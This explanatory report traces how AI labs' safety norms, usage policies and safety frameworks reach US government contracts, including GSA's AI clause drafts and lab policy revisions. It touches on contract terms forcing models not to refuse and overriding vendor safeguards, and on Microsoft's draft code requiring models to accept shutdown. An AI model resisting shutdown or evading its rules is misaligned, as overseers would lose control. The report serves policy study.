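# How safety and accountability norms from leading AI labs reach government contracts, military software and public infrastructure

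## What AI labs' safety norms are and how governments buy AI

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their rules for these models cover what customers may do, testing before release, publishing the results and monitoring afterwards. Governments buy the same models for office work, public services and military planning, and some of the labs' rules carry over to government use. Norm diffusion is the spread of a rule or practice from the organisations that started it to others that adopt it. Governments also influence the labs. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, and its contract requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center*.

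Model cards began as voluntary documents and have become a contract term. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every model, giving its intended uses, its test results and the uses it does not suit. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Vought (2025), who directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets purchasing policy, told federal agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to request model, system or data cards whenever they buy a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, supplied the contract clause. The clause requires contractors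 to document each system's capabilities, limits and known risks for the life of the contract, at no extra charge. If a contractor does not correct a failure to comply within a set period, the department may withhold payment, suspend particular functions or pursue termination.

The cards' purpose changed when the federal government adopted them. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to expose errors that fall on particular groups, such as the poor performance of commercial face recognition on darker-skinned women. Vought was carrying out an executive order titled Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, and agencies are to use the cards to check that a model is truthful and ideologically neutral. He exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable.

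### The norms and where they began

A usage policy, which many firms call an acceptable use policy, lists what customers may and may not do with a model. A lab makes it binding by including it in its terms of service or licence, and can cut off a customer who breaks it. Libraries, schools, employers and websites had such policies long before AI labs did (Klyman, 2024). Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions, 69 of them in Anthropic's policy and 46 in OpenAI's. Twenty-six developers explicitly banned disinformation or misinformation, but only seven named weapons and seven named surveillance. The true figures may be higher, because the study required near-identical wording to count a match. Even so, labs do not appear to share a single norm on military use that a government could accept or refuse.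 Some labs go further and declare red lines, uses they say they will not permit under any contract.

Model cards were based partly on datasheets for electronic components, reporting standards in medicine, and warning labels on food and toys. Today's longer version, the system card, reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards, and often covers the product around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone. The contents of cards still vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found the most extensive safety testing in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, while Meta's for Llama 4 gave much of its space to environmental footprint and fine-tuning. Across 100 model cards, technical topics appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical topics often appeared less than half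 the time. An agency that asks for "a card" without specifying its contents may therefore get very little information about safety.

Testing before release requires a developer to measure what a model can do and how it fails. Carmakers, aircraft makers and drug companies did this before AI developers. Mitchell and colleagues pointed to a 1998 US Food and Drug Administration rule requiring companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender, and complained that machine learning had no standard stress tests.

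In red-teaming, people play the adversary and try to make a system fail. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. The US military was using the term by the 1960s when it modelled Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The National Security Agency brought the method to computer security in the 1980s, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed it for AI. The US government then adopted the labs' vocabulary in an executive order that required companies to share red-team results, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024); the order has since been rescinded. Military red teams questioned a whole plan, including whether anyone should carry it out, but Majumdar and colleagues object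 that AI companies mostly probe a finished model for flaws. A defence ministry that copies current lab practice would therefore adopt a narrower method than the one militaries developed.

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published plan linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it promises to apply. For instance, the lab commits to stronger security and misuse controls before releasing a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, modelling it loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It credited the idea to ARC Evals (now METR), which tests models for dangerous abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such documents. All twelve describe safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability,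 nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which they would halt development.

Staged release means putting out a smaller or restricted version first and watching for misuse before releasing more. In 2019, OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator. It first released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and held back one with about 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) presented staged release as a likely foundation of responsible publication in AI. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) traces the practice to computer security, where a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker first and the public later. Critics of OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same field, because security researchers have also long argued for prompt and full disclosure.

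Monitoring after release means logging use, looking for abuse and checking whether performance drifts. Incident reporting requires someone to pass on what goes wrong. Both are established practices in computer security, and Majumdar and colleagues want AI teams to adopt them in full. The Energy Department's clause is milder. It requires the contractor to give users a way to report bad outputs, deal with the reports, and send the government summaries on request. The contractor must also give advance written notice of changes likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. The clause sets no deadline for reporting a serious failure.

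### How the US government buys AI

What happens to AI labs' safety norms in a government sale depends on which parties sign the contract. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that nobody can assess whether a lab's red lines are enforceable without knowing the contract type.

Agencies ordinarily buy AI through a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchases. The agency and vendor sign directly, and the FAR supplies default clauses and a procedure for disputes. Unlike a private customer, the government can end the contract for its own convenience and direct changes to it. In return, the Contract Disputes Act protects the contractor, but the process is slow. A lab that believes an agency has broken an agreed limit must usually keep performing while it files a claim and waits, and it can usually win only money. The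 agency can withhold payment or terminate the contract for default.

Under a government-wide schedule, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, signs a long-term contract with a vendor or reseller that fixes prices and basic terms, and other agencies place orders under it. FAR rules still apply, so the remedies are much the same. An ordering agency can terminate its own order, while disputes over the underlying terms go to GSA. Because GSA's terms apply to every agency that orders, a clause it drafted in 2026 matters across government. The clause would require vendors to accept use of their products for any lawful government purpose.

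An Other Transaction agreement is a US contract type outside the FAR. The agency and the vendor again sign directly, but they negotiate all the terms. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply, so a vendor has a hearing, a right to terminate or any other remedy only if it bargained for one. Commercial firms tend to like the format. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) found, through a survey and interviews, that decision-makers at AI firms favour contracts they can negotiate, adjust and sign quickly. But this freedom is risky for a lab that wants to protect its usage policy, because the protection depends on the lab's bargaining position. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, a two-year prototype deal worth up to $200 million, was of this type. When the company later refused to drop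 its red lines, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, a finding that bars or restricts a supplier on national security grounds.

When an agency buys through a cloud provider or an integrator, the lab may never sign a contract with the government. A cloud provider sells access to the model on its own computers, while an integrator sells a product with another firm's model built in. The agency contracts with this intermediary, which has a separate commercial agreement with the lab. If the agency breaks the lab's usage policy, the lab's contractual claim is normally against the intermediary, and the agency must press the intermediary for any missing documents. Vought conceded in his memorandum that how much an agency learns will depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate through the distributor. Klyman found that these commercial agreements often contain use restrictions, but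 that outsiders cannot tell how far the agreements alter the lab's published policy. One partial remedy is a flow-down clause, which the main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. The Energy Department's clause applies to subcontractors at every tier.

The routes can also overlap. While Anthropic had its own agreement with the Pentagon, its model Claude was running on classified networks inside Maven Smart System, a product of the integrator Palantir. Two sets of terms could therefore apply to the same model.

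On all these routes, legal remedies mostly come after a forbidden use has happened. To stop one as it happens, a lab needs its safety stack, which consists of the refusals trained into the model and the classifiers, access limits and monitoring that the lab runs around the model. This works only where the lab still controls the safety stack after delivery.

### Why organisations copy rules

Political scientists usually give four explanations for why rules spread: compulsion, competition, learning and imitation. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) tested them together on three types of antismoking policy in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence for all four.

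Compulsion came from state governments, which could force cities to act. But compulsion need not involve a threat. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) also applies the term to lenders and powerful states that promise aid in return for a policy. A purchase contract that makes payment conditional on a system card fits that description well. Governments can also compel developers by law, as California does with Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it.

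Cities also competed, watching neighbours that might take their business. Competition among labs can push safety up or down. Anthropic hoped its framework would start a "race to the top" in which rivals matched its safeguards. But in 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted to his staff, in remarks that Tillipman quotes, that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted.

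Learning and imitation are harder to separate. In *Policy Diffusion*, Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) define learning as influence from a policy's success or failure elsewhere, and emulation (imitation) as influence from how appropriate the policy seems. A city is learning if it studies an earlier adopter's results, and imitating if it follows a bigger city because bigger cities shape what seems appropriate. Responses to GPT-2 included something close to each. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large version of a similar model, GROVER, partly because OpenAI's argument persuaded them. This is learning only in a loose sense, since nobody yet knew whether staged release worked. The start-up AI21 Labs looks more like an imitator, since it released a model of 345 million parameters on the grounds that others had already released that size.

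The difference may affect how long a norm keeps spreading. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, imitation was shorter-lived than the other three processes. That result concerns how long a larger city's example influenced other cities, not whether they later repealed what they had copied, and applying it to AI labs would require new evidence.

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three processes that make organisations more alike: coercive (pressure from the state and other powerful bodies), mimetic (copying others when the right course is uncertain) and normative (standards that members of a profession carry with them). A security engineer who joins a lab and sets up a red team because that is how security people work would be an example of the normative kind. The paper gives the market a smaller role than Shipan and Volden's findings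 would suggest. It argues that the state and the professions had replaced competition as the main force behind bureaucratic change.

### Three levels of adoption

An organisation can adopt a rule without following it. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often build accepted rules into their formal structure because this brings legitimacy and resources. Sociologists call the resulting gap between formal rules and daily work "decoupling", which *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* reviews.

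A norm can be adopted in text, where an organisation has written the rule down; in practice, where people follow it; or in enforcement, where someone can act when a person or firm breaks it. The Energy Department's clause is adopted in text when a contracting officer puts it in the contract. It is adopted in practice when the contractor runs the bias tests and keeps the documents current. It is adopted in enforcement when an official who learns of a failure has the power and the means to issue a notice and withhold money.

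The levels can come in a different order. For example, a lab can enforce a norm by using a classifier to block a use that no government contract mentions. Labs also put norms in writing in their usage policies, but they rarely disclose how they enforce them.

### Telling diffusion from separate invention

Two organisations with the same rule may have arrived at it independently. *Transnational diffusion* reports a consensus that diffusion results from interdependence, so a shared rule counts as diffusion only if one organisation's choice affected the other's. To show this, a researcher has to establish which organisation had the rule first and find a traceable link: a citation, a stated reason, shared wording, or a person who moved from one organisation to the other.

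Staged release spreads easily from one AI developer to another. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, Crootof (2019) names the groups that followed OpenAI's example within eight months and gives the reasons for several of them. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, rebuilt the withheld version of GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but decided not to so that he could help establish a norm of responsible release.

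It is harder to trace who influenced whom in the case of frontier safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic in publishing one, and describes the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic (2026), which has an obvious interest in this account, largely agrees and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, and most of the twelve were published only after that. For the later adopters, this promise may explain as much as Anthropic's example does.

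Dates alone can't show whether the Pentagon took red-teaming from the AI labs. If it asks a vendor for red-team results, the request comes after the labs adopted the practice, but the Pentagon had red teams decades before the labs existed. The link to the labs is much clearer for usage policies in civilian purchasing, because Vought's memorandum says the original model developer typically drafts the document that agencies must request.

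## Checking whether the labs still hold the norm

A buyer or legislator who copies a lab's rule may be copying one the lab has already dropped. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, and Google deleted its weapons pledge in February 2025. Meta kept its ban but exempted the US government in November 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its safety framework.

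Readers can check a rule by comparing dated versions of the text, reading any exceptions for government customers, and finding out who in the company can change it. What the document governs also matters, because a usage policy, which restricts customers, is much easier to turn into a contract term than Google's AI Principles, which concern what Google itself will build.

### Google's weapons pledge

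Google's pledge began as a concession to staff who objected to its work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the partnership in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The Pentagon continued the project without Google, and it grew into the Maven Smart System.

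The 2018 principles ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". They did not rule out all military work. Pichai said at the time that Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, as BetaNews' *Google says it will continue to work with the military on AI* (2018) reported.

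On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of things it would not build. The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, which promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" so that the work suits users' aims, is socially responsible and respects generally accepted international law and human rights. The new text describes how Google will decide what to build instead of naming products it rules out. International law permits many weapons, so Google could now build some of them without breaking its own principles.

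James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, as Fortune (2025) reported. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) accused the company of backtracking. The privacy group EPIC objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025) that vague language had replaced clear commitments and would allow work on weapons and surveillance. EPIC's reading is closer to the text, because the new principles permit weapons work but don't announce any.

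The employees whose protest had led to the pledge had no formal power to keep it in place. A buyer who relied on the pledge depended on the company's management and on employees' continued willingness to object.

### OpenAI's deletion and Meta's exemption

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January the company rewrote it. The new version barred users from harming themselves or others and still mentioned developing or using weapons, but dropped the reference to the military and warfare. OpenAI described the rewrite as making the policy clearer, so someone who read only that description would have missed the deletion. Sam Biddle reported it on 12 January in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

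OpenAI explained that people can more easily remember and apply a broad principle such as "don't harm others". It added that some national security uses fit its mission, and pointed to cybersecurity tools it was already developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security firm Trail of Bits, told Biddle that the old text plainly disallowed military use, whereas the new text stressed flexibility and obeying the law. She pointed out that much military activity is lawful. The same problem later arose with "any lawful use", the contract standard that lets a government use a model for anything the law allows.

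Both versions banned weapons development, so a buyer who checked only for that ban would have seen no change. The deletion mattered for other military work, such as logistics, planning and intelligence analysis.

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibits military, warfare and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, as could their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. The ban stayed in the policy and still applied to everyone else. Anyone comparing versions of the policy would have missed the exemption, because Meta announced it in a blog post.

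Clegg argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard. A few weeks earlier, Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker had argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that commercial models are a poor basis for military intelligence and targeting, partly because adversaries could exploit the personal data in them. Meta's ban was also hard to enforce. Three days before Clegg's post, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta said this broke its policy, but a company cannot cut off a user who already has a copy of the model.

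### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

Anthropic publishes dated versions of its usage policy and keeps the old ones online, so they are easy to compare. The table sets the *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, beside the version in effect since 12 November 2026.

| Subject | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who uses Anthropic's products | Anyone who submits inputs, including through cloud providers, resellers and products that integrate Claude |
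| Weapons | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons | Also no software for testing or operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and no arming of drones |
| Tracking people without consent | Covers location, emotional state and communications; lists battlefield management as an example | Adds biometrics, movements, associations and analysis of data already collected; still lists battlefield management |
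| Law enforcement | General ban, with exceptions for office work and missing persons | Ban on making or suggesting decisions to investigate, arrest, prosecute and so on, and on uses that impair civil liberties |
| Government contracts | Anthropic may tailor the limits if it judges the safeguards adequate | The same sentence, word for word |

The weapons ban has become much more specific. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the November changes as clarifications that draw on misuse the company had seen over the past year. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude for weapons guidance or control software. An intermediate version, in place by spring 2026, already banned designing "weaponization and delivery processes", according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*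 (2026), a record kept by a site that tracks companies' terms. Anyone judging a contract dispute needs to know which version was in force when the parties signed and whether the contract adopts later ones.

The law enforcement rule changed in a less obvious way. In 2024, it forbade any police use that appeared on neither list. The present wording allows such a use unless one of the specific bans covers it. When Anthropic removed the old exceptions in August 2025, it wrote in *Usage policy update* that the new language "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". That may be true of how the company applies the rule, but a legislator who copied the 2024 text would have a stricter law than one who copied the 2026 text.

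Both versions list battlefield management as an example of tracking people without their consent, so neither clearly bans battlefield software that tracks only a unit's own supplies.

The sentence that matters most to government buyers has not changed. It lets Anthropic agree different limits with certain government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and the safeguards deal adequately with the possible harms. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) described the first use of this power. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to identify covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military activity. Anthropic said it was adapting its terms to governments' needs and legal powers, but would keep the bans on weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations.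 By December 2025, a later Anthropic support page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, had added domestic surveillance to that list.

The same page lists what Anthropic considers when choosing agencies: whether the model suits the task, what the law allows the agency to do, whether the agency will keep talking to the company, what safeguards exist, and how much independent and democratic oversight there is. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic sets no threshold for meeting them and alone decides whether an agency qualifies. Another lab or a legislature could use the same list and reach quite different results.

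Some changes to a lab's norms don't appear in its usage policy. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers working in classified settings. The company said the models had passed the same safety testing as its others and refuse less often when given classified material. A buyer who wants to know which norms come with Claude Gov would have to ask how the models behave as well as what the contract permits.

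### Anthropic's safety framework

Anthropic has changed its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more often than its usage policy. It had issued nine versions of the framework by July 2026, five of them that year, and still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the framework "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in February 2026. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and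 cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match.

Anthropic's stated reason is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The company concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

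The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, offers the best defence. The post argues that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy that way in conversation, and that the text read as unconditional. Both sides can be right, because the document's opening summary made a flat promise and the right to revise it appeared elsewhere. Anyone copying such a promise should decide deliberately whether to include its conditions.

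Smaller revisions can also show what happens to a rule when it is hard to meet. In its policy's first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be good engineering, but a buyer who had copied the three-month rule would now be asking for something Anthropic had dropped. Other revisions added oversight. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

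The framework also has a clear amendment procedure, which is unusual among these documents. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log what changed. The usage policy has no such procedure and only reserves Anthropic's right to update it.

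Under California's Senate Bill 53, a developer that weakens its own framework can also weaken its legal duty, so a legislature that wanted the old promise would have to write it into the statute. GovAI thought it better for a lab to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments that nobody would follow in practice, but worried that other labs would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

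### Government demand or a new view of security

The labs may have changed their military rules to sell to governments that wanted to buy, or because they came to see the world as more dangerous and decided that democracies needed their models for defence. These explanations are hard to tell apart because government interest in AI and worry about China grew over the same period.

The design of the exceptions suggests that government demand drove them. Anthropic said explicitly that it was adapting its terms to government needs, and it permitted particular tasks for particular agencies. Meta exempted US agencies and their contractors. OpenAI was already working with DARPA when it deleted its ban.

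The evidence that the labs changed their view is mostly what executives said. Manyika and Hassabis wrote about geopolitical competition, and Clegg about the contest with China. These statements are weak evidence, since a company that only wanted the sales would have good reason to say the same. Google's behaviour is slightly stronger evidence, because it dropped its pledge altogether even though an exemption for one customer would have been enough to win that customer's business.

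Demand doesn't explain everything either. In 2018 Google gave up Pentagon work because its staff objected, and in 2026 Anthropic kept its red lines even though the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic's tighter weapons wording of November 2026 is weaker evidence, because the company can still negotiate separate terms with governments. Neither explanation fits the rewrite of Anthropic's safety framework, which the company blamed on competition among developers.

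Internal documents would be the best evidence of why a lab loosened its rule. If its leaders drafted the looser rule before any agency approached them, that would suggest they had changed their minds. If the draft followed an agency's request and matched its wording, demand would be the better explanation. Outsiders could also look at cases where the two motives would lead to different behaviour. A lab that had really changed its mind would probably offer similar terms to allied governments that buy very little, and keep the looser rule after losing a big contract. Comparisons with labs that had no prospect of defence sales would also help. Even then, both motives could have played a part, since the officials who buy AI also brief companies about threats, and those briefings may change the companies' views.

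Based on the evidence so far, customer demand explains who received exceptions, and for which tasks, better than a general change in the labs' views does. The evidence does not show whether the labs would have loosened their rules without a customer.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which offers a chance to watch a norm before it is settled (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing the task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must let a task fail if it can finish only by getting around the rules.

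Such rules could appeal to a military or a public agency because they concern whether the people in charge can stop a system, without restricting how they use it. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published the draft, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. An agency that copied the draft today would be asking for behaviour that Microsoft had not yet trained its models to show. Before relying on the revised version, an agency should compare it with the draft and ask Microsoft whether government versions of its models will follow the same rules.

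## Writing lab documents and duties into civilian contracts

A lab's system card or usage policy goes through several stages before it becomes a condition of sale. In July 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow certain principles. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then told agencies which lab documents to request as evidence. Purchasing agencies, including the General Services Administration (GSA), turned those instructions into clauses, which contracting officers put into contracts. GSA's first draft of its clauses would have overridden some of the lab rules that agencies were collecting.

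### What agencies must request

Vought signed two OMB memoranda on buying AI. The first, M-25-22 (April 2025), *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, applies to solicitations issued from the end of September 2025, 180 days after its date. Its stated aims are to support a competitive American AI market, protect taxpayers' money by tracking performance and managing risk, and involve staff from across an agency in purchases. Many of its terms draw little on the labs' safety norms and instead protect the buyer's data and its freedom to change supplier. For example, a vendor may not train a commercial model on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent.

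The second, M-26-04 (December 2025), requires agencies to request model, system or data cards, the acceptable use policy, user guides, and a way for users to report bad outputs. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must also add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable. They may ask for more detail on training, bias tests and controls when they need it.

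The declared purpose comes from the president's order on "woke AI", which sets two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

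There is no agreed test for neutrality, and the order partly allowed for this. It directed OMB to let vendors show compliance by disclosing system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question), specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and to avoid requiring model weights where practicable. Labs already published cards and usage policies, so agencies could request them without creating new work. However, a card written to report dangerous capabilities may reveal little about political slant, and OMB set no minimum score on any safety test. Requesting a usage policy also does not commit an agency to following it.

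Under the order, a vendor must also pay the cost of decommissioning the system if an agency terminates the contract because the vendor failed to comply and did not correct the failure within a reasonable period. GSA had to write its clause to accommodate that instruction.

### NIST's shared vocabulary

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (identify the context and what could go wrong), measure (test for it) and manage (act on the results). It also lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including reliability, safety, security, transparency and privacy.

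This vocabulary lets a buyer compare documents from different labs. One lab may describe its red-teaming in a system card and another in a safety report, but both are evidence for the "measure" function. A contracting officer can ask what each lab measured, what it found and who decided to release the model despite any problems.

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to provide, on request, system documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines", such as system cards. Contractors would also have had to supply information for the impact assessments that another OMB memorandum, M-25-21, requires. The draft covered existing commercial documentation, so a lab that already published a thorough system card would have had less to do than one that published none.

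"Consistent with NIST" is a weak contract standard. The framework is meant to suit many kinds of organisation, so it prescribes no card template and no passing score. Two vendors could supply very different evidence and both claim to be consistent with it. An agency that wants particular tests, such as how often a model gives harmful instructions under adversarial prompting, has to name them in the order.

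GSA's second draft also divided suppliers into four roles that, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), followed NIST's framework. A developer trains the model, a system operator hosts it, a system integrator adapts it to a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product. A lab that trains and hosts its own model and sells a chatbot directly to agencies might fill all four roles. GSA dropped the role definitions from the final text.

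### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA published the first draft on 6 March 2026, five days before OMB's deadline, alongside a planned update to its main government-wide schedule, the Multiple Award Schedule. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) describes the draft as putting the president's order and OMB's guidance into contract form. After industry objected, GSA published a second draft on 17 June, took comments until 3 August, and issued the final text on 28 September.

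The final clause is a class deviation, a change to purchasing rules that an agency can make before formal rulemaking. GSA's senior procurement executive had explained the procedure in a January memorandum on other rules, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). Contracting officers may use a deviation immediately and must use it in new solicitations from its effective date, in this case 19 October. They may also add it to an existing contract if the contractor receives something of value in return. The deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation.

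The final clause covers chatbots, AI agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It doesn't apply to a contractor's purely internal use of AI. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the June draft exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools. Many office workers will use AI through these tools, so the change could bring much ordinary government use under the clause.

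The table compares the three versions, and the June column shows the main changes from March. The table draws on GSA's March text, Crowell & Moring's summary of the June draft, and Will's and Wiley's accounts of the final text.

| Subject | 6 March draft | 17 June draft | Final text, effective 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to use | Irrevocable, for "any lawful Government purpose" | Limited to the purposes and scope of the contract or order | Will reports no return to the March licence |
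| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden, but with no duty to retrain the model | Crowell & Moring mentions no ban on refusals | Will mentions no ban; the clause overrides conflicting vendor policies |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Truthfulness and neutrality, with DEI as an example of dogma | Principles kept, DEI example removed | List of principles removed; "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
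| Flow-down | Contractor responsible for its AI suppliers' compliance | Separate clauses for four supplier roles | Applies to AI subcontractors that handle government data |
| Notice periods | 7 days for weaker guardrails; 72 hours for security incidents | Agency must also give written notice before terminating for cause | 7 days for weaker guardrails; 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |
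| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | As in March | At any time |
| Decommissioning liability | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap, and only if the contractor fails to correct the problem after notice | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

### Whose rules govern use

The March licence would have let the government use a model without being bound by the lab's usage policy. It gave the government the right to use the system for any lawful purpose and specified that the system "must not refuse" a request because of the contractor's or lab's discretionary policies. The clause would also have prevailed over any conflicting commercial terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* summarised the effect as "Vendor safety policies are overridden". The Pentagon was also seeking "any lawful use" terms in military contracts, and Venable noted that Anthropic had objected to them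 in its dispute with the department.

The draft did not require a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights. A lab would therefore probably have had to switch off a filter that blocked lawful requests on policy grounds, but could have left in place any refusals trained into the model. The wording was awkward because the clause still forbade trained refusals that reflected the lab's policy, even though the contractor had no duty to retrain the model, the most obvious remedy.

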